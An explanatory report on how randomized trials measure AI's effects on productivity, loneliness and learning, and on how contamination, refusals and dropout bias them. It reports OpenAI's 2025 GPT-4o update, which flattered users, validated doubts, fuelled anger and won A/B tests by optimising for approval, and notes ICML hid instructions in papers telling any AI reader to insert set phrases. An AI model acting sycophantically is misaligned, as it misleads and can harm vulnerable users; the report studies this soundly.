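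Persuasive AI might lead people to buy things they later regret, so the researchers also checked returns and product ratings. Neither got worse, and returns fell for two of the tools. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because only buyers can return a product and the AI changed who bought, so the buyers in the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

In Microsoft's trial with IT administrators, an AI agent suggested changes to the rules that control who can log in to a company's systems. Participants did four tasks in a simulated company, and both groups could use any other AI tool. The agent raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.66 out of 4. Participants with the agent took 40 minutes on average and the others took 62, so the agent group took 35% less time. The published figure of 43% is larger because it compares the 40 minutes with an estimate of how long the control group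 would have needed to reach the same accuracy. The time savings for two of the tasks, 60% and 45%, include only people who answered correctly, and because more people did so with the agent than without it, they compare different kinds of people.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, puts productivity gains at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments it covers used simple, well-defined tasks. Participants in a timed trial spend the whole session on work that suits the tool, whereas such work may be a small part of the week in a real job, and many people with access do not use the tool even for that. This helps explain why access to Alibaba's assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about five seconds.

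### Why saved minutes need not become output

The completed trials measured time, ratings, code or sales, but not profit. The value of saved time to an employer depends first on whether there is more work to do. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a European financial company whose call centre trainers received AI analyses of their trainees' calls. The company introduced the system in stages, without random assignment. Calls became about 10% shorter, but workers did not handle more calls per day on average, because customers decide when to call. They did handle more on the busiest days.

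For example, suppose ten workers each spend 480 minutes a day answering calls. If each call takes eight minutes, they can answer 600 a day. If calls shorten to 7.2 minutes, they can answer about 667. On a day with 500 callers, they answer 500 either way and have more time between calls. On a day with 650 callers, they answer 650 instead of 600. The company gains on quiet days only if it gives the workers something else to do or employs fewer of them.

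Workers can also spend saved time on other activities. Dillon and colleagues found that workers with Copilot gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", which they define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without Outlook activity. Less email increases this measure almost automatically, whatever people do instead. The estimate for completed documents ranges from a 2% fall to a 10% rise, so a modest gain in output is possible. Meetings may have become more useful without becoming shorter. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report by Dillon and colleagues, found as many firms with significant increases in meeting time as with significant decreases.

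To judge whether a licence is worth buying, an employer needs to know how much of the saved time becomes useful work. If an hour of a worker's time is worth $40 and a licence costs $30 a month, saving 1.3 hours a week is worth about $225 a month when all of that time is put to good use. The licence would therefore cover its cost if about 13% of the saved time became useful work, but the Copilot trial cannot show whether the true share is above or below that.

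Workers may not get shorter hours either. People with Copilot spent 18 minutes less a week on email outside working hours, a small gain in free time if they did not fill it with other work. Dillon and colleagues cite research in Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no measurable effect of workplace chatbots on hours or earnings. Pay arrangements matter because a salaried worker who finishes early may just get more to do, whereas Alibaba pays its customer service workers largely by the chat, so they can earn more by working faster when enough customers are waiting.

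One worker's extra output can also create work for colleagues. Someone has to review every pull request, and the Copilot trials did not measure reviewers' time. At Microsoft, the estimated number of comments per request rose by 23%, but the standard error was 28 points, so this could be chance. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference in Copilot's effects between workers with more colleagues who also had it and workers with fewer. But even in the group with more, the typical worker had only two.

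Neither study measured the effects on colleagues without a licence, who may have had more code to review or longer documents to read. An employer could measure these effects by randomizing the share of each team that gets licences and comparing how much work whole teams finish. The French job placement experiment similarly randomized the share of people treated in each local labour market.

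## When the comparison group uses AI anyway or refuses to do without it

The workplace trials above needed a control group that went without the tool. That was easy to arrange when the tool was new or only the employer could supply it. Now many people rely on AI and can open a rival product on their phones. Some refuse to join a trial that might take AI away from them, and others join but use it even when assigned to the control group. Refusals change which people and tasks a trial covers, and AI use in the control group makes the two groups more alike.

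### METR's two experiments with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of two experiments by METR. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had been on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, splitting work into smaller pieces when using AI could not inflate the results.

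The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The raw gap was 34%, but the analysis adjusted for the AI-allowed tasks being slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The result applies to people who knew their code very well and used tools that are now long out of date.

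METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. It paid them $50 an hour, less than in the first experiment. The table's figures for both experiments come from METR (2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
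| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither interval excludes zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too small. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though the lower pay probably also put people off. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

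### How missing tasks hide the benefit

One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. In an invented example of how this affects the estimate, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on six of them and eight hours on the other four.

All ten tasks: 100 hours without AI, 6 × 9 + 4 × 2 = 62 hours with it, a saving of 38%

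Four best tasks withheld: 60 hours without AI, 6 × 9 = 54 hours with it, a saving of 10%

The coin toss is still fair, and 10% is correct for the six tasks that entered the experiment, but not for the developer's work as a whole.

Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem because they bias the comparison itself. If half of a developer's tasks take two hours without AI, half take 20, and AI halves both times, the averages should be 11 hours without AI and 5.5 with it. But if the developer abandons every long task that must be done without AI, the average without AI falls to two hours, and AI appears to make work take almost three times as long. Adjusting for each task's forecast length corrects much of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that turn out harder than the developer expected.

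The argument that METR's estimates are too low assumes that the tasks people withhold, those on which they expect AI to help most, are also the ones on which it does help most. The first experiment showed that such expectations can be very wrong. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that they were at least partly right. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 6% overall. TFD also made a rough calculation that assumes half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest measured gains, which raises the saving to 20%. TFD does not offer this as a best guess, and no calculation can recover data on tasks that were never submitted.

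The time a task takes has also become harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent did the task, and did not know how many hours to report. METR (2026) points out that assigning tasks one at a time may also understate how much AI can help someone who runs several agents at once.

### What METR has tried instead

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which should make people more willing to work without AI. It could also set the tasks itself so that developers cannot withhold any, but those tasks would be less like their usual work. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would risk months without AI, and the estimate would be less precise. METR's other options are surveys, records of ordinary work and tests of AI agents working alone.

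METR's publications since then have mostly relied on evidence without a control group. For the transcript analysis, METR took 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because people give AI the tasks that suit it and also do things they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half is only 2.5 times as productive overall. Epoch AI, a research group, has applied the same method to the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex.

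METR (2026), published in May, surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first experiment had misjudged their speed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual.

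Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that research output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. But AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa's only experimental evidence on this was METR's first trial, in which developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the factor for research output to about 2.1. Even an old, small randomized trial can therefore provide a correction that usage records cannot, although the interval for the 1.83 estimate runs from 1.22 to 2.57.

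### When the control group uses AI

Contamination was slight in METR's first experiment. In 54 screen recordings, METR's staff found three cases where developers used AI when they weren't allowed to. Developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. In many settings, the control group uses AI far more than it did in METR's experiment. The earlier correction for ads, which divides by the share of the treatment group that saw them, then fails because it assumes no use in the control group.

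Take a trial in which 90% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group use AI, and average scores are 5 points higher in the treatment group. If access never discourages anyone from using AI, random assignment implies that both groups contain the same three kinds of people:

- 40% would use AI whichever group they were in.
- 10% would not use it in either group.
- 50% use it only if they are in the treatment group.

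Assignment makes no difference to AI use among the people in the first two lines, so it should make no difference to their scores. The whole 5 points must come from the remaining half:

5 = 0.40 × 0 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.50 × effect of use

effect of use = 5 / 0.50 = 10 points

In general:

effect of use = (average outcome in treatment group − average outcome in control group) / (share using AI in treatment group − share using AI in control group)

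The 10 points apply only to the people whose AI use was changed by the assignment. The 40% who would use AI regardless may gain much more or much less, but the trial can't measure their gain because none of them went without it. As AI spreads, more people will use it regardless of assignment, so the formula will apply to a shrinking and increasingly unusual minority.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina were given a business problem to solve, and a random group also got an AI assistant. In the treatment group, 84% used the assistant, and an estimated 13% of the control group used some AI against the rules. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated. Dividing these by the difference in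 use between treatment and control, about 70 percentage points at both education levels, gives effects of use of roughly 1.24 / 0.70 = 1.8 and 0.83 / 0.71 = 1.2 standard deviations.

### Where the formula fails

The division is valid only if assignment affects outcomes solely by changing whether people use AI. Trials of AI can easily break this condition. A control group that resents losing AI may make less effort, or may work harder to show it can do well without it. People who would use AI in either group may also use a better model, or use it more, when the trial gives them access. If that raises their scores by 2 points in the example above, they account for 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 of the 5 points, and the true effect of starting to use AI is (5 − 0.8) / 0.50 = 8.4 points.

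Assignment also must not lead anyone to do the opposite of what was intended. An employee who receives a clumsy official assistant might stop using a better one at home, and a student might try a chatbot only because a teacher has banned it. The formula also assumes no interference between participants, so it fails when colleagues share AI-written work.

Even when all these conditions hold, dividing by a small difference in use magnifies the uncertainty. If the 5 points have a margin of error of 4, the effect of use is 10 points with a margin of 8.

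Measuring use is also hard. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) describes a large test that the machine learning conference ICML ran in 2026. Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, the conference randomly banned some from using AI and allowed others to use it for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper or polishing their text. On papers with reviewers from both groups, those allowed to use AI wrote reviews that were 199 characters longer on average. A typical review was about 3,500 characters long.

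| Measure of AI use | AI banned | AI permitted | Difference | Implied effect of use on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own reports | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69.0 points | 288 characters |
| Text detector | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 1,555 characters |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures, and its two results differ by a factor of five. The survey included reviewers who had chosen their own policy, so it probably exaggerates the difference in AI use among reviewers who were randomly assigned one. The detector classifies finished text, so it cannot tell whether someone used AI to understand a paper. Its errors also shrink the measured difference. A detector that catches 70% of users and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else would measure a true difference of 60 points as 30, which would double the estimated effect of use.

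### Preventing and detecting forbidden use

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, asked their 16 interviewees about this problem. One contrasted AI studies with drug trials, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. Someone with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. Interviewees also said that short sessions in a controlled room limit cheating but resemble ordinary work less, while a study of real work over several weeks gives people many chances to use AI or pick up tips from those who have it. Paying for good performance makes people try harder, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

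Their remedies included restricting laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, and scheduling the two groups at different times to keep them apart. Interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. The amnesty can be anonymous if it records each person's group, because the formula needs only the share of each group that used AI.

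Monitoring catches some of the remaining AI use. Cruces and colleagues recorded when participants left the page and saved their answers every minute. They found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of a chat, for 6% of the control group, and suspicious jumps in length for another 7%. But 31% had left the page at some point, and if all of them had used AI, the estimated effects of using it would be about a third larger. In the papers it sent to reviewers under the ban, ICML hid instructions telling any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. This flagged only about 1.5% of their reviews, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI. The method can prove individual violations, but it is a poor measure of how common they are.

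Excluding people who broke the rules, as some interviewees would, is risky because people who cheat are seldom typical. Imagine that 80% of students would score 70 on a test without AI and 20% would score 40, and that AI adds 10 points for everyone. If everyone in the treatment group uses AI, that group averages 74. If all the weaker students in the control group cheat and the researchers remove them, the control group averages 70 and AI appears to add only 4 points. If the researchers keep them, the control group averages 66, and the difference in scores is 8 points. Use differs by 80 percentage points between the groups, so the researchers can correct for the cheating by dividing 8 by 0.80, which gives the true effect of 10 points. Researchers should therefore use admissions and monitoring to measure use, and keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. *Experimental Evidence on the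 Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports the effects of access and of ChatGPT use side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes the estimate.

### Putting bounds on dropout

Researchers can't keep everyone in the analysis when some people leave and their outcomes are unknown. In the Argentine trial, 64% of the treatment group and 66% of the control group finished. Because these rates were similar, and the finishers in both groups had similar recorded characteristics, dropout is unlikely to explain such large effects. When the rates differ more, researchers can calculate how much the missing people could change the estimated effect.

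Consider a trial that assigns 1,000 people to each group and records whether they pass a test. In the treatment group, 900 stay and 720 of them pass (80%). In the control group, 800 stay and 560 pass (70%). The apparent effect is 10 percentage points. The widest bounds come from assuming the worst and then the best about everyone who left:

lowest: 720 / 1,000 − (560 + 200) / 1,000 = −4 points

highest: (720 + 100) / 1,000 − 560 / 1,000 = +26 points

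A narrower range, which economists call Lee bounds, requires the assumption that losing AI makes some people leave but never makes anyone stay. The treatment group then contains 100 extra people who would have left if they had been in the control group. Nobody knows who they are, so the analyst removes 100 people who passed, and then instead 100 who failed:

lowest: 620 / 800 − 560 / 800 = +7.5 points

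highest: 720 / 800 − 560 / 800 = +20 points

These bounds apply to people who would stay in the study whichever group they were assigned to. They could help with METR's unfinished tasks, since METR knows which tasks those were, but not with tasks that developers never submitted or people who never joined.

### Encouraging use instead of forbidding it

An encouragement design leaves everyone free to use AI and gives a random group a reason to use it more, such as a free subscription, a training session or reminders. Enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part because they don't have to give anything up. The analysis uses the same formula. If 75% of the encouraged group and 60% of the others use AI, and their outcomes differ by 1.5 points, the effect of use is 1.5 / 0.15 = 10 points.

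Because the difference in use is so small, the trial needs about 44 times as many people as one with perfect compliance. The encouragement must also affect outcomes only by changing whether people use AI. A free subscription probably meets this condition better than a training session, which may teach people things that help them without AI. Even then, the result applies only to people whom a small encouragement can persuade to use AI.

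Studying committed users requires a stronger incentive to give up AI. METR asked its survey respondents how much they would have to be paid to go without AI for a month, and suggests that a future survey actually remove access for some respondents at random. That would resemble the Facebook survey described earlier, but researchers could also measure what happened to people's work. Unless the payments were very generous, the people who accepted would still be those who value AI less.

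### What remains measurable

The effect of having AI at all is becoming harder to measure, but many decisions don't depend on it. ICML's organizers needed to know what a ban would do, given that some reviewers would ignore it. The intention-to-treat effect measures this. On a scale of 1 to 6, the two groups' scores for the same papers differed by 0.002 points, with an interval of about 0.07 either way, so the choice of policy hardly affected the scores.

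Comparing one model with another also remains practical. Both groups have AI, so few people have a reason to refuse, although some may still switch to a model they prefer. An employer can use such a trial to judge whether a newer model is worth its price, but like any A/B test, it measures only the difference between the two models.

Researchers can also compare more use with less, for instance by randomizing how large an AI budget each worker gets. The result holds only over the range they test. Suppose the first 10 hours of AI use a month save a worker 20 hours and the next 10 save 5. Researchers who compare 20 hours of use with 10 will measure a saving of half an hour per extra hour of use. Applying that rate to all 20 hours would give a total saving of 10 hours, when the true figure is 25.

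## Measuring harm to users: engagement, wellbeing and learning

Researchers can still compare two versions of a chatbot when nobody is willing to go without AI, but they will detect a harm only if they measure it. AI companies' tests usually track how much people use a product and how they rate it, and a chatbot can do well on both while making its users worse off.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days later and then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

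Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared their ratings (thumbs up or thumbs down), their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. People seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off", but no test before the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

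*The New York Times* investigated the episode and interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the newspaper's account, in which the update won its A/B tests because people came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that its testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, favourable test results outweighed the testers' doubts.

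Neither account suggests a problem with the randomization. The update probably led people to give higher ratings and return more often. But it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used to train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so the A/B test was not an independent check.

The test also compared the update only with the previous version, which The Decoder says was sycophantic too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted newspaper investigation, describes emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March, a month before the update. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Even if OpenAI had measured sycophancy, an A/B test between two sycophantic versions could only have shown which was more sycophantic.

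OpenAI adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately but together may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately cannot detect a combined effect, which is another reason to keep a holdout on the original version.

The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases justify concern, but incident reports cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

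OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a later update cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Tests of what a model writes are a good first check because they are quick and expose nobody to a harmful version, but like any benchmark, they don't measure the effect on users.

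### Long-term outcomes and early indicators

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One remedy is to keep the test running and ask both groups the same questions weeks or months later, for instance about loneliness, sleep or decisions they regret. The survey has to include people who have stopped using the product.

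A company that releases a new model every few weeks cannot wait six months for each result. It needs an early indicator, a measure that responds quickly and predicts the long-term effect. To find out whether an indicator works, the company needs past experiments that measured both. For experiment number k, let sₖ be the effect on the indicator and yₖ the effect on the long-term outcome. The company can then fit:

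yₖ = a + b × sₖ + eₖ

For a useful indicator, a is close to zero, so a change that doesn't affect the indicator is predicted to have no long-term effect, and the errors eₖ are small. Suppose the indicator is the share of conversations in which people express dependence on the chatbot. Four past changes to the chatbot moved this share by +2, +1, −1 and −2 percentage points, and loneliness six months later by +0.05, +0.02, −0.03 and −0.04 standard deviations. The fitted line has a = 0 and b = 0.023, so a new version that raises the share by 3 points should raise loneliness by about 0.07 standard deviations. A real company would need many more than four experiments, because chance affects every estimate. The prediction could also fail for a new feature that affects loneliness in some other way.

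A correlation across users is not enough to show that a chatbot harms them. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot about loneliness, so their conversations would predict their loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on it.

OpenAI has some of what such an indicator needs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, describes 25 automatic classifiers that flag signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names. Among roughly 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with these signs. That supports using the classifiers to describe how people use ChatGPT, but it does not show that a change in the signs predicts a change in wellbeing.

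Some of the classifiers also assess the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. A version with a warmer personality would score higher even if its users were unaffected, so these classifiers are unsuitable for comparing versions. Selection also affects comparisons. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's messages showed more of these signs in text. The trial's assigned conversation topics might explain part of the reversal, but differences between people who choose voice and those who choose text probably explain some of it too.

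### Three trials that measured loneliness

Researchers have measured loneliness directly in several randomized trials, three of which show how much the choice of comparison matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues had regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT and OpenAI trial, which compared ways of using ChatGPT. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika, a companion chatbot, with word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025).

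| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 regular ChatGPT users | 14 days, with a follow-up two weeks later | No AI assistants for 14 days or for one day | 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break (p = 0.03) |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 who finished | 28 days | Text or two kinds of voice, and three kinds of conversation | 0.03 to 0.04 lower with voice than with text, on a scale of 1 to 4 |
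| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 21 days | Replika or word games, 10 minutes a day | No significant difference |

The deactivation experiment ran between May and July 2026. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Most used it mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for one day in the control group and for 14 days in the treatment group.

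The reduction in loneliness is small and would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the treatment group also reported more social support (0.10 standard deviations) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18). According to the abstract, they spent more time socializing, but the average increase over the two weeks was not statistically significant (0.13, p = 0.077), although the gap between the groups widened significantly over that time. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

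### How strong is the deactivation result?

Everyone in the experiment knew how long they had to go without AI. Someone who gives it up for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, or guess that the researchers hope so, and answer the survey accordingly. These expectation effects are hard to avoid because people notice when ChatGPT is blocked. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day so that everyone would feel they were in the same kind of study. This probably helps, but someone on their tenth day without AI still has more reason to look for changes than someone who stopped for a day.

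The evidence is mixed on whether participants' expectations shaped their answers. Participants did not report better mood or general wellbeing, as they probably would have if they had simply been reporting what they hoped for. But two weeks after the experiment, the treatment group reported using AI considerably less than the control group did, while records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference. The records are too imprecise to rule out the reported difference, but they do not confirm it. In future trials, researchers could ask participants beforehand what effect they expect, and measure social contact without relying on memory, for example with phone records.

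Participants may have substituted other AI products for ChatGPT. The extension checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from any device, but it could not detect the use of other assistants on their phones. Of the treatment group members who finished, 81% complied fully. Forbidden use would normally make the measured effect too small.

Participants may also have turned to other people for help, which is the researchers' main explanation for the result. When asked how their social lives had changed, 8% of the treatment group mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% reported little or no change. If this explanation is right, people with helpful friends gain company when they give up AI, but people without them may just lose the help. Another 9% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, which they might also have gained by giving up television.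 A third group that gave up some other screen activity for two weeks would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of free time and expectations.

Dropout is also a concern, because 86% of the treatment group completed the final survey compared with 74% of the control group. The treatment group received an $80 bonus for complying and the control group $5.71. The Lee bounds described earlier would remove about 14% of the treatment group's finishers. If loneliness is roughly normally distributed, removing the least lonely 14% would raise the group's average loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than enough to reverse the result. That is an extreme case, and using each person's loneliness at the start would narrow the bounds considerably. Zhao and colleagues' estimates changed little when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out.

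The p-value of 0.028 is also not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. It implies a standard error of about 0.045 and a 95% interval from −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers had registered separate hypotheses for two main outcomes, loneliness and mood, and correcting for two tests would double the p-value to 0.056. They had also planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all five. The planned type of analysis gave an estimate of similar size.

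The effect was still present two weeks after the experiment ended (−0.16, p = 0.016), which makes a fluke less likely, though the same people answered both surveys and many had dropped out by then. OpenAI paid the participants through a research grant but had no role in the study, and the result is unfavorable to its product. The experiment suggests that everyday AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but it needs repeating with a larger sample before anyone treats the effect as established.

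### Why the other trials do not contradict it

The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can only compare ways of using ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but nobody can tell from the trial whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused the drop.

Even those comparisons are uncertain, because the main analysis adjusts for how long people spent with the chatbot. Random assignment affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text, 5.6 for a neutral voice and 6.2 for a more engaging one. Someone who spends six minutes a day with the text version is therefore unusually keen compared with someone who spends the same time with the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal time compares different kinds of people and brings back selection bias. Comparing everyone assigned to each mode without this adjustment would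 have been safer. The results are also less certain because only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. The trial did not randomize how much people used it beyond the daily five minutes, so this is a correlation. People who became lonelier during the month may have used the chatbot more in response.

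The Replika trial did have a group without a chatbot, but the trial was small. With 78 and 77 people finishing in the two groups, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.45 standard deviations, by the formula given earlier. Detecting an effect of 0.10, like the one in the deactivation experiment, would require about 1,570 people per group. The trial makes a large effect on loneliness unlikely for people who are told to use Replika for 10 minutes a day, but it provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued using Replika after the trial, while 62% of the other group said they had continued playing word games.

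All three results could be correct. Regular users may have stopped asking friends and colleagues for help after years of using ChatGPT, while three weeks of Replika would not change a newcomer's habits. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which fits this explanation, although long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

### What people can do after AI is removed

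AI can also change people's abilities, which neither ratings nor usage would show. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments in which one group practised with an assistant based on GPT-5 and the other practised alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

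| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24), so the evidence that people did worse is more consistent than the evidence that they gave up more often.

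The first experiment has a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. They excluded 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 41 of 163 from the other, including a few for inattention. If everyone excluded would have solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%, so the rule could account for the whole gap between them. The second experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone a short test before AI was available, and the gap fell from 16 points to 6.

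The remaining gap could have several causes. The control group solved 11 problems on its own, while many in the AI group watched the assistant solve them, so the AI group may have missed practice without losing existing skill. People may also have been annoyed that the assistant had disappeared, or seen little reason to try because their pay was fixed. The control group lost a help panel at the same moment, which controls for the interruption but not for the loss of easy answers.

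In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had used AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the few who never used it solved 89%, far more than the control group, though both groups had practised without AI. This suggests that stronger students avoided the assistant. Similar selection may partly explain the gap between hint users and answer seekers.

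### Gains that lasted a week

AI access had the opposite effect at Middlebury College. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 students spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

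Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations, p = 0.021) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.068). The second result is only marginally significant. It also depends on the analysis, since the July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports 5.1 points. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more often in the AI group, and this could account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. In the second session, nobody was seen breaking the rules or admitted to it.

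The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. The Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had a reason to learn. They mostly asked AI to explain concepts, whereas Liu and colleagues had given their assistant the solution to every problem in advance. The skills also differ, since a clear explanation can teach someone facts about gene editing, but people get better at fractions mainly by doing them. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether months of AI use erode skills people already have.

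### Testing people both with and without AI

A company that tests people only while they have AI cannot tell whether they have learned anything. Let A₁ be the treatment group's average score with AI, U₁ its later score without AI, and U₀ the control group's score without AI. Assume the tests are equally difficult. Then:

gain while using AI = A₁ − U₀

effect on unaided skill = U₁ − U₀

At Middlebury, graders rated essays students wrote with AI access 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's, partly because AI had done some of the writing. A week later, the same students wrote essays without AI, and these were rated 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group's. The small group who had mostly let AI write for them no longer had an advantage on these later essays.

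When the two effects have opposite signs, their relative importance depends on how often people work without AI. Suppose trainees score 80 with AI, people who trained without it score 60, and the first group scores 54 when AI is removed. The gain while using AI is 20 points and the loss of unaided skill is 6. If q is the share of work done without AI, the overall effect is:

(1 − q) × 20 − q × 6

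This is positive as long as q is below 77%. The calculation leaves out the skill people need to notice when AI is wrong, so the loss may matter even to an employer whose staff almost always have AI.

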